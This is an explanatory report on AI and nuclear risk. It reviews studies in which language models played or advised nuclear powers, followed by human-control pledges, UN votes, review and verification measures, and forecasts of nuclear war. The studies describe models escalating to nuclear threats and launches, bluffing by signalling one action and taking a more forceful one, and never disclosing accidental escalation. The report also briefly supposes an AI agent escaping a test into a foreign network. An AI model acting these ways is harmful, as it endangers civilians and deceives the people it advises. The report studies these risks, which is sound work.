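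*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models Rivera's team tested escalated at first, whatever the starting situation, and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The simulated countries tended to build up their arms, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This suggests that such training reduces escalation but doesn't eliminate it.

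The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed with the details of the scenario. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that this wargame had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether the models would have used nuclear weapons more readily than people.

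Rivera's team tested models released in 2023 or earlier, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The results are now mainly of historical interest, though later researchers have reused the study's design.

### Payne's crisis game

The best-known recent simulation is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

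The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. On each turn a model works through three steps:

- It assesses the situation, including how far it can trust the opponent's statements.
- It forecasts the opponent's next action.
- It announces what it intends to do (the signal) and chooses what it will really do (the action).

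Both sides move at the same time, so neither can see the other's current choice. A side can signal one action and take another, which let Payne measure how often the models bluffed. Claude usually did what it had signaled when the stakes were low, but most of its higher-level actions went further than it had signaled.

The models choose from 30 actions. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to their positions before the crisis, and 11 are diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps. The other 10 are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to attacking the opponent's capital and cities.

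The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. To simulate accidents, whenever a model chooses a nuclear-level action, there is a 5–15% chance that the program replaces it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident is told that the action was unintended.

Both sides went at least as far as a nuclear signal, such as an alert or a threat, in 95% of the games. The next table shows how often each model escalated further. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while a strategic attack would hit the opponent's cities.

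| Level reached, share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it was told in the prompt that the opponent was preparing to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2 never chose to attack the opponent's cities. In one case it had chosen a final warning before a strategic attack, and in the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, which already meant starting to use nuclear weapons on a large scale.

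No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating option they chose was a return to the starting positions, which they picked 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, territory decided the winner, and a side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much.

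GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of six without. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

That conclusion is sound, but the deadline may not have caused the difference. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean the end of the model's government, and the model had to consider every option. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The percentages are also rough because each model appeared only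 14 times.

At least one accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have told their opponents that it was unintended, but none ever did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. The scoring may also explain why no model disclosed an accident, because accidental escalation gained territory and a model had little reason to disown it. A real government that fired a weapon by mistake would have a very strong reason to say so.

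### The 95% figure

News outlets described Payne's results inconsistently. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* claimed that they launched strikes in 95%. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one nuclear detonation in 20 of 21 games.

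The confusion partly comes from Payne, who uses the same figure, 95% or 20 of 21 games, for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for the share that saw "tactical nuclear use". He counts a game as tactical nuclear use if at least one side reached that level or a higher one. He also wrote in a blog post that "nuclear use was near-universal", as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports.

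The second count can include games in which no weapon was launched, because two of the levels above tactical use are only threats. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening the opponent's cities would count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made a strategic threat when neither side had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those were three separate games and nobody used a weapon later in any of them, the count would fall to 17 of the 21 games. The number of games with deliberate use could be lower still, because an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a limited strike.

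So the claim that the models launched strikes in 95% of games is unsupported, though the true figure could still be high. Some other numbers in the coverage are unreliable. Computer Weekly says GPT-5.2 made tactical strikes in 79% of its games, but that is Gemini's figure. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% of games, which is close to the rate for individual players, who used tactical weapons in 32 of 42 appearances.

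### Single decisions instead of games

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the data company Scale AI tested models on single decisions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The rest cover arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries into each scenario and added sentences to some, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

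In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five options:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The two nuclear options together made up between 8% and 23% of each model's answers, with the Chinese models ERNIE lowest and GLM highest. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. Payne had concluded that the taboo did nothing to stop his models.

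The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five repeats on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some repeats and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation was inevitable because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to 1. They also shuffled the order of the options each time. But neither randomness nor the order of the options is a good reason to recommend a different policy.

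A model's inconsistent answers could matter in practice because an official can repeat the same prompt. If the model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An official who already favoured a threat could then present the answer as independent support.

Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

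The country being advised affected the models' answers more than sentences added to the prompt did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding a warning that the state's survival was in danger, together with a mention of a nuclear strike, raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. The difference between countries may reflect doctrine rather than bias, since some states threaten early nuclear use and others rule it out. An official would need to know whether the advice was based on a country's doctrine or just its reputation.

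### Why the numbers differ so much

Nuclear use was 64–86% in one study and under 2% in the other. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage measures | Games in which a model reached a level at least once | Individual answers |
| Decisions in each crisis | About 16 per side on average | One |
| The model's role | Leader of a fictional country | Adviser to a real country |
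| Goal | Gain territory and win | None beyond recommending an action |
| Effect of earlier choices | Each turn builds on the last | None |

A choice that a model makes fairly rarely on any one turn can still appear in most games. If a model has a 10% chance of making a nuclear threat on each turn, independently of what happened before, the chance that it makes at least one in 16 turns is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With a 2% chance per turn, the figure would be about 28%.

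The results are closer if one counts Payne's individual choices instead of his games. The models made about 650 choices. Payne lists 28 at the level of tactical use or higher that left the opponent another turn to respond. At most 42 more could have come on the last turn of each game, one for each side. Choices at this level therefore made up between 4% and 11% of the total. That is still more than 2%, but Payne's count includes strategic threats, which Jensen and colleagues would not count as nuclear use.

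The rest of the gap probably comes from the situations the models faced. In Payne's game, a model might have to respond to an opponent that had already used nuclear weapons, with defeat one turn away. The benchmark asks about one moment in a crisis and doesn't reward winning. The share of nuclear options doesn't explain the gap, because it was smaller in the game (a third) than in the benchmark (two-fifths).

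A difference between models cannot explain it either, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. The model almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Its results were even more extreme in a third study, which used a simple board game.

### Prompts in Japanese and English

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country called Alpha, which competes with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and Beta cannot retaliate. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model makes one decision, in the tenth and last round. A nuclear launch always wins the game without penalty. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

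Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or winning before the last round, and ran each version 30 times per model in each of four languages. For three of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which each recommended a launch.

| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% |
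| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% |

When Alpha was level or winning, the three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 English runs and five times in 180 Japanese runs. Sonnet accounts for most of this difference, with 40 of the English launches and all five of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs in either language.

Touchent also tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning made the difference, by giving Sonnet the version in which Alpha was winning and telling it which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. A Claude model had translated the prompts, so a mistranslation could have affected the main results, but it cannot explain the fall from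 93% to 37%, because the English prompt was the same in both cases.

Sonnet's launch rate also depended heavily on the instruction to reason in English. It launched in 40% of the English runs without the instruction and in 93% with it. The instruction has no strategic content, yet this 53-point change was nearly as large as the one from switching from English to Japanese reasoning. Any single launch rate from this game is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

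Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons concentrates on their victims, and that models learn this association in training. Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs or civilian deaths. In English, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This is only a correlation, and the moral language might follow from the decision instead of causing it. French also reduced Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning, although France has never suffered a nuclear attack. The choice of language seems to affect Sonnet's decisions, but the cause is uncertain.

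If the effect extends to real advice, two allied governments could ask the same model about the same crisis in different languages and get different recommendations. Neither would have an obvious way to tell that the language had caused the difference.

### Making a model more cautious

Other small changes may make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this with a version of Rivera's wargame, using only the neutral starting situation and a small model, Mistral-7B. They ran the game ten times with each change and measured the average escalation score per country.

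| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%, much less than telling the model to think about de-escalation. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, but this could be partly due to chance, because there were only about six across the ten unmodified games.

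Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, because officials will use them anyway and can control them with simple methods. Their evidence is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. They tested only one small model, and the simulated countries still escalated over the 14 days even with the best instruction. They chose a model with little safety training as a hard test, and a model with more safety training might respond differently.

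A lower escalation score doesn't mean better advice. The experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, and a model could get a low score by recommending surrender to every threat. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good. The same methods could also increase escalation, since an official could just as easily add a sentence about showing resolve as one about de-escalation.

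### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

These experiments mostly measure what a model recommends or does when nobody stands between it and the outcome. What matters for nuclear risk is how much the model changes what a leader does. One can write this in a simple form:

change in the chance of a nuclear threat = a × (m − h)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises, that a leader would make one in 5% of crises without the model, and that the leader adopts the model's recommendation instead of his own choice in 10% of crises. The model then raises the chance of a nuclear threat by 1.5 percentage points. But if the leader would make a threat in 25% of crises without the model, the same model lowers the chance by half a point.

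The benchmark estimates m for its own scenarios. Jensen and colleagues, Payne, and Touchent all lack human answers for comparison, so their studies can't show whether the models are more dangerous than the people they would advise. Payne's results look alarming next to the record of real leaders, none of whom has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but those leaders were not playing a game. Many people would probably launch in Touchent's board game too, since a launch guarantees victory and nobody really dies.

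The incentives in the games are the strongest reason not to apply their results directly to real crises. In Payne's game, a country loses some of its forces in a nuclear war, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins, so a model that escalates may just be playing well. The results are still relevant, because a real official could also give a model too narrow a goal. If a general asked only how to avoid losing a piece of territory by Friday, the request would closely resemble one of Payne's scenarios with a deadline.

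The benchmark's forced choices are a smaller problem. They leave out options a real adviser could raise, such as sending a private message or asking for better intelligence. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 40 times across all four subjects, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. For 28 of those 40 answers, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the model's alternative to the answer it had usually given before.

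Limiting a model to an advisory role provides little protection by itself. Touchent's models were advisers, and most of them recommended a launch nearly every time. The person who can reject the advice provides the protection, and how much depends on the time and other information that person has.

Officials are also more likely to ask a model to interpret an opponent than to choose a nuclear response, so the models' forecasts in Payne's game may be more informative than their launches. Claude's forecasts were close to the opponent's actual action 66% of the time. But the models made some of their worst mistakes near the deadlines. In two games, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear use, citing its record of not carrying out threats. On the same turn each time, GPT-5.2 chose a drastic escalation that an accident turned into all-out war. An adviser that made this mistake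 could encourage a leader to ignore a serious warning. However, the models were forecasting one another's behaviour, and they might be better or worse at forecasting people's.

The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. These may make better decisions in a crisis, or they may only be better at winning games that reward escalation. Armed forces would also use a model with their own instructions, documents and software, which could change its answers as much as switching to a newer version would.

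### Testing the effect on people

To find out whether a model changes human decisions, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive its advice. They could recruit officials and officers with crisis-planning experience and give them all the same simulated crisis. One group would get no advice, another would get a language model's recommendation, and a third would get the same recommendation attributed to a human staff officer. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the advice changed decisions, and comparing the last two would show whether knowing it came from AI made a difference.

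The researchers should also vary the advice, giving some participants an escalatory recommendation and others a cautious one. This would help distinguish a model that changes people's minds from one that only makes them more confident in their first choice, which would need a different remedy. Letting participants question the model would make the test more realistic, since an official could challenge a weak argument or keep asking until the model gave a better one.

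Suppose 20% of officials would choose a nuclear threat without advice and 30% with it. Such an experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few governments would release so many senior officials for an exercise. Researchers could use fewer people by giving each person several scenarios, or they could use junior officers, who might behave differently from a president's advisers.

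None of the simulations described here tested people working with models. Lamparth's team studied experts and models separately, and Jensen and colleagues list studying the two together as a task for future research. The closest evidence is an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which West Point cadets sometimes followed wrong AI advice when identifying aircraft, a different task from deciding how to respond in a crisis.

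## Pledges, laws and reviews that keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly declared that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. These pledges cover different parts of the process, and very few are legally binding.

### What governments have promised

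The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in 2022, in a paper for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament, and the other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three countries' *Explanation of vote* (2025) repeated the promise at the United Nations that October, so the American position survived a change of president.

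Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a narrower statement when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. Member of parliament Manish Tewari presented India's view in a speech to a UN committee on 19 October 2026, as described in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges @UN Disarmament Debate* (2026).

All of these are political statements, which a government can drop without breaking any law. The United States also has a statute, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024. It makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The table gives the operative words of each commitment and of a UN resolution from December 2025.

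| Commitment | Operative words | Stage it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 and 2025 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Advice, decision and launch | Political statement |
| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision | Political statement |
| Section 1638, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Launch | US law, as a statement of policy |
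| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems | The whole system | Recommendation |
| India, 2026 | The decision "should be taken by humans" | Decision | Political statement |

Section 1638 declares a policy, but it doesn't forbid any particular system, withhold money or set a penalty, so a court would have little to enforce. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced with colleagues in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it never became law. Even that bill would have allowed AI to influence the warnings and advice a president receives.

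Israel has made no pledge and could hardly do so, since it doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea has moved in the opposite direction with a 2022 law under which a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. This could mean that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim Jong Un, rather than that a computer would launch the missiles. Either way, this arrangement needs outside scrutiny more than any other.

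### Why the nuclear powers rejected the UN resolution

Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution "demands" human control of these systems and urges nuclear powers to publish policies confirming it, including that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

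The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

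The United States, Britain and France explained briefly that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They have a point about the text, which mentions AI's possible help with verifying disarmament but not that better software might prevent false alarms. Some governments friendlier to the proposal had similar doubts. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial transcript, Switzerland supports the resolution but complains that it could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Switzerland also says one paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents.

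The missing benefits don't fully explain the three votes against, because Japan also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities but only abstained. The three Western powers had already promised almost everything the resolution asks for, so they were probably objecting mainly to other countries setting terms for their command systems, rather than to human control.

Russia did not join the Western statement, and its reasons are less clear. In talks on autonomous weapons it has long argued that existing international law is sufficient, and the same view would explain its vote here. The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar text in 2024. The American delegation objected to the companion resolution out of fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, as quoted in *U.S.,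 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Neither Britain nor France opposed that resolution.

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a Singapore research institute, describes the NC3 resolution as a useful platform for further talks. The resolution is very modest. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico assured other delegations when it presented the draft that it was proposing no new mechanism or process and no extra spending. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition and that the nuclear powers had still not supported it. The resolution guarantees only a place on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. India made its statement during that session's disarmament debate.

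### Treaty conferences and the US-China channel in 2026

The NPT would be the natural place for the five recognised nuclear powers to accept firmer commitments. Its members hold a major review about every five years. The latest ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), the third in a row to do so. An agreement at the review would not have covered India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

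The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons altogether, but none of its 75 members is nuclear-armed. At their first review conference, in December 2026, the members called on nuclear powers to ensure human control and warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report. The conference may influence public opinion, but it can't bind governments that reject the treaty.

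Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have also produced little. Around 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, and a separate General Assembly resolution on such weapons won the support of 163 states in October 2026, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But a week-long UN conference in November ended with a promise of up to two more years of discussion, after opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. One campaigner called this "pushing the can down the road" (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). If these governments won't accept binding rules for drones, they are unlikely to accept them for nuclear command.

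The most practical step of the year came on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, when the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits AI in nuclear forces, though officials could use the dialogue to discuss what the 2024 statement means in practice.

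A crisis communication channel between governments only helps if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and Beijing declined. Chinese officials have tended to treat such calls as a favour that depends on the state of relations, which is a serious weakness because the channel matters most when relations are bad.

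### What "human in the loop" leaves open

A system has a human in the loop if it can't complete an action until a person approves it. This doesn't guarantee that the person knows enough to decide well.

Suppose a leader with sole authority to launch thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack is coming. Ten intelligence sources each give an independent judgement, and each is right 80% of the time. Three report an attack and seven report none. Each report of an attack multiplies the odds by four (80% divided by 20%), and each report of no attack divides them by four. Together, the ten reports divide the odds by 4⁴ = 256, which lowers the chance of an attack to 0.04%.

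Now suppose that software ranks the reports by urgency and shows the leader only the top three, all of which warn of an attack. If he treats them as ordinary independent reports, he will multiply the odds by 4³ = 64 and conclude that the chance of an attack is 88%. But even if no attack was coming, at least three out of ten such sources would report one about 32% of the time. If he knew how the software chose the reports, he would take this into account and put the chance at about 26%.

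All three reports were genuine. The leader made the decision himself, so his launch order would be consistent with the US-China statement and with the principle of positive human action in Section 1638. It might break the broader promise by the United States, Britain and France, since choosing the evidence is arguably an action "critical to informing" the decision. But the three countries haven't explained what human control of that step requires, so it might be enough for an officer to glance at the software's list before passing it on.

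Leaders have always depended on other people to select their evidence, and a frightened aide could pick the same three reports. But a leader can ask an aide what he left out, and different aides tend to leave out different things. A single program might filter the reports for every adviser in the room, and then none of them would have seen the seven reassuring ones.

American nuclear forces already use AI to sort information. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", in reference to analyzing and interpreting large amounts of data. This suggests that AI's role is larger than maintenance and training, though it doesn't show that AI chooses what a president sees in a crisis.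 Kimball also worries about oversight of war plans. A president who chose freely among several options would still be relying on software if software had drawn them up.

### Reviews, separate warnings and tests

Fail-safe reviews are the measure best suited to finding such hidden dependence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, under the former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. As a result of the first review, the Navy had changed its procedures by 1997 so that the crew of a missile submarine needed a code from outside to launch.

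Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment would work largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately before it entered service. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI may invalidate both assumptions. It adds that developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand the models, so a review panel would need people from both groups.

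Such a panel could trace each item in a simulated presidential briefing to its original source and note every program that had altered or ranked it. It could also switch the AI off during an exercise to see whether officers could still do the job, or feed in false data and count how many people noticed. It would have to repeat this work after major software updates, because a new version of a model may fail in new ways.

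Separate sources of warning reduce the danger of a shared error. American practice already calls for two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. The same rule could apply to software, so that at least one route from sensor to commander doesn't depend on the AI model or its training data. This costs money and will sometimes produce conflicting results, which may frustrate officers, but a conflict is often the first sign that an alarm is false.

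Testing catches errors that engineers can imagine and reproduce, but it is much less useful for showing that a rare error will never happen. If a model handles 3,000 simulated alarms without a mistake, its designers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 alarms. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million, they would need about three million flawless tests. Both figures assume that the simulations resemble a real crisis, which nobody can confirm beforehand.

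### Limits, notification and time

A government can also keep AI out of certain jobs. It could stop language models from drafting new nuclear options during a crisis, or from summarising warning data unless an officer can see the originals. These rules would protect the advice a leader receives, which most existing pledges don't cover. They would also slow armed forces down somewhat, and commanders might drop them when speed seemed most valuable. A ban on systems that could launch a weapon by themselves would prevent the most direct kind of machine error, but it would be less useful because few leaders want such systems anyway.

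Notification reduces the danger that one side will mistake the other's accident for an attack. A government might tell its rival that a warning system had malfunctioned, or that an AI agent had escaped from a test and entered a foreign network. Russia and the United States set a precedent at the end of 1999, when their officers watched missile-warning data together at an air base in Colorado in case the change of date confused either country's computers. The two governments agreed in 2000 to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing such data, but it never opened.

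Of these measures, lengthening decision time addresses the most dangers. It gives officers a chance to check a suspicious alarm, look for missing reports or wait for a call from the other side. A state can gain time by giving up plans to launch on warning, or by storing warheads away from missiles, as China did for decades. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN General Assembly resolution calling for such steps. But weapons on low alert may be easier to destroy, and if two rivals rushed to put their warheads back on missiles in a crisis, each might fear that the other would finish first. These steps are safest for a state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea, because it can wait and still retaliate.

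### What another state could check

Arms control has usually dealt with things that inspectors can count, such as the warheads and missiles limited by New START. A program that ranks intelligence reports, however, might run on a single server, and a technician could replace the program within minutes of an inspector's departure. A rival allowed to examine the server would also learn how to deceive or attack the system. The table compares what a rival could check about each measure with what it would have to take on trust.

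| Measure | What a rival could check | What it would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Whether the law requires them and who carries them out | The findings, and whether anyone acted on them |
| Separate warnings | That different satellites and radars exist | That they don't share software |
| Testing | Published methods and results | That the model in service is the one tested |
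| Limits on AI's uses | Published doctrine | That the software obeys the doctrine |
| Notification | Whether a message fits the rival's own data | That there were no unreported incidents |
| Longer decision time | Whether warheads are stored away from missiles | A promise not to launch on warning |

Only the last measure has a part that inspectors could verify with much confidence, and they would need access to storage sites to do it. Monitoring large data centres, which some researchers propose as a way to limit the most advanced AI, wouldn't help much here, because a warning classifier needs far less computing power than those systems.

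A pledge can still be worth making without inspections if the state has its own reasons to keep it. Leaders who guard their power closely don't need inspectors to stop them from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The pledges are therefore most believable on launch authority, where states are least tempted to break them. The temptation is stronger with AI that filters intelligence, because armed forces want its speed and rivals can't see how they use it. Governments would do better to adopt reviews, separate sources of warning and testing for their own protection, without waiting for a treaty.

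### AI as a tool for arms control

AI could help verify limits on nuclear weapons, and may be more useful for that than inspectors would be for checking limits on AI. The General Assembly's NC3 resolution encourages research on this use of AI. Software could compare satellite images of a missile base over time, pick out small underground explosions from earthquake records, or search trade data for equipment used to make warheads. It might also help inspectors use the radiation from a sealed container to confirm that it holds a real warhead, without revealing the warhead's design.

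Monitoring a treaty is easier than finding missiles to destroy them. Suppose a state hides one forbidden launcher, and each month of satellite monitoring has an independent 30% chance of detecting it. An attacker who had to find the launcher within a month would probably fail, but a treaty monitor with a year to look would have a 98.6% chance of detecting it (1 − 0.7¹²). A government would have to weigh that risk before cheating.

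False accusations are the main difficulty. If the software checks 1,000 permitted sites each month and wrongly flags 1% of them, it will produce ten false alerts. Analysts could dismiss most of these by looking at the images, but the rest would need an explanation from the other government or an inspection. New START has ended, so the United States and Russia no longer have inspections that could settle such a dispute. The accused state might also demand to know how the software reached its result, which the accuser may be unable or unwilling to explain.

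Images used to count launchers could also help an attacker choose targets, which is a particular problem for a small force such as China's. To limit this risk, both sides could agree on the software and the images it may use, and have it report only whether the number of launchers exceeds the limit. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the software.

In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The group would first meet in 2027 and could examine such ideas. The United States voted against the proposal because of the cost. Egypt voted for it but warned that nuclear powers could use technical discussions as another excuse to delay disarmament.

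## How much risk AI adds

The risk AI adds depends on how much it changes the chance of nuclear war and how likely such a war is to become an existential catastrophe. Forecasters have estimated the chance of nuclear war and climate scientists have modelled its effects, but AI hardly appears in their work.

### How likely is nuclear war?

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists, by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Between March and May 2024, nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. Members of the US public answered a shorter version.

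| Group | People | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' median is about 0.24% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05%. The experts' own estimates differed by more than the gap between the two medians. A quarter of the experts put the risk over the full period at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5% or more.

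It is hard to know which group to believe. Superforecasters have the better record, but most of the evidence for this concerns events one to six months away. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and the survey was only in English. The third of experts who were worst at guessing their colleagues' median answer gave by far the highest forecasts, with a median of 25%. This doesn't prove them wrong, because people often assume others share their views.

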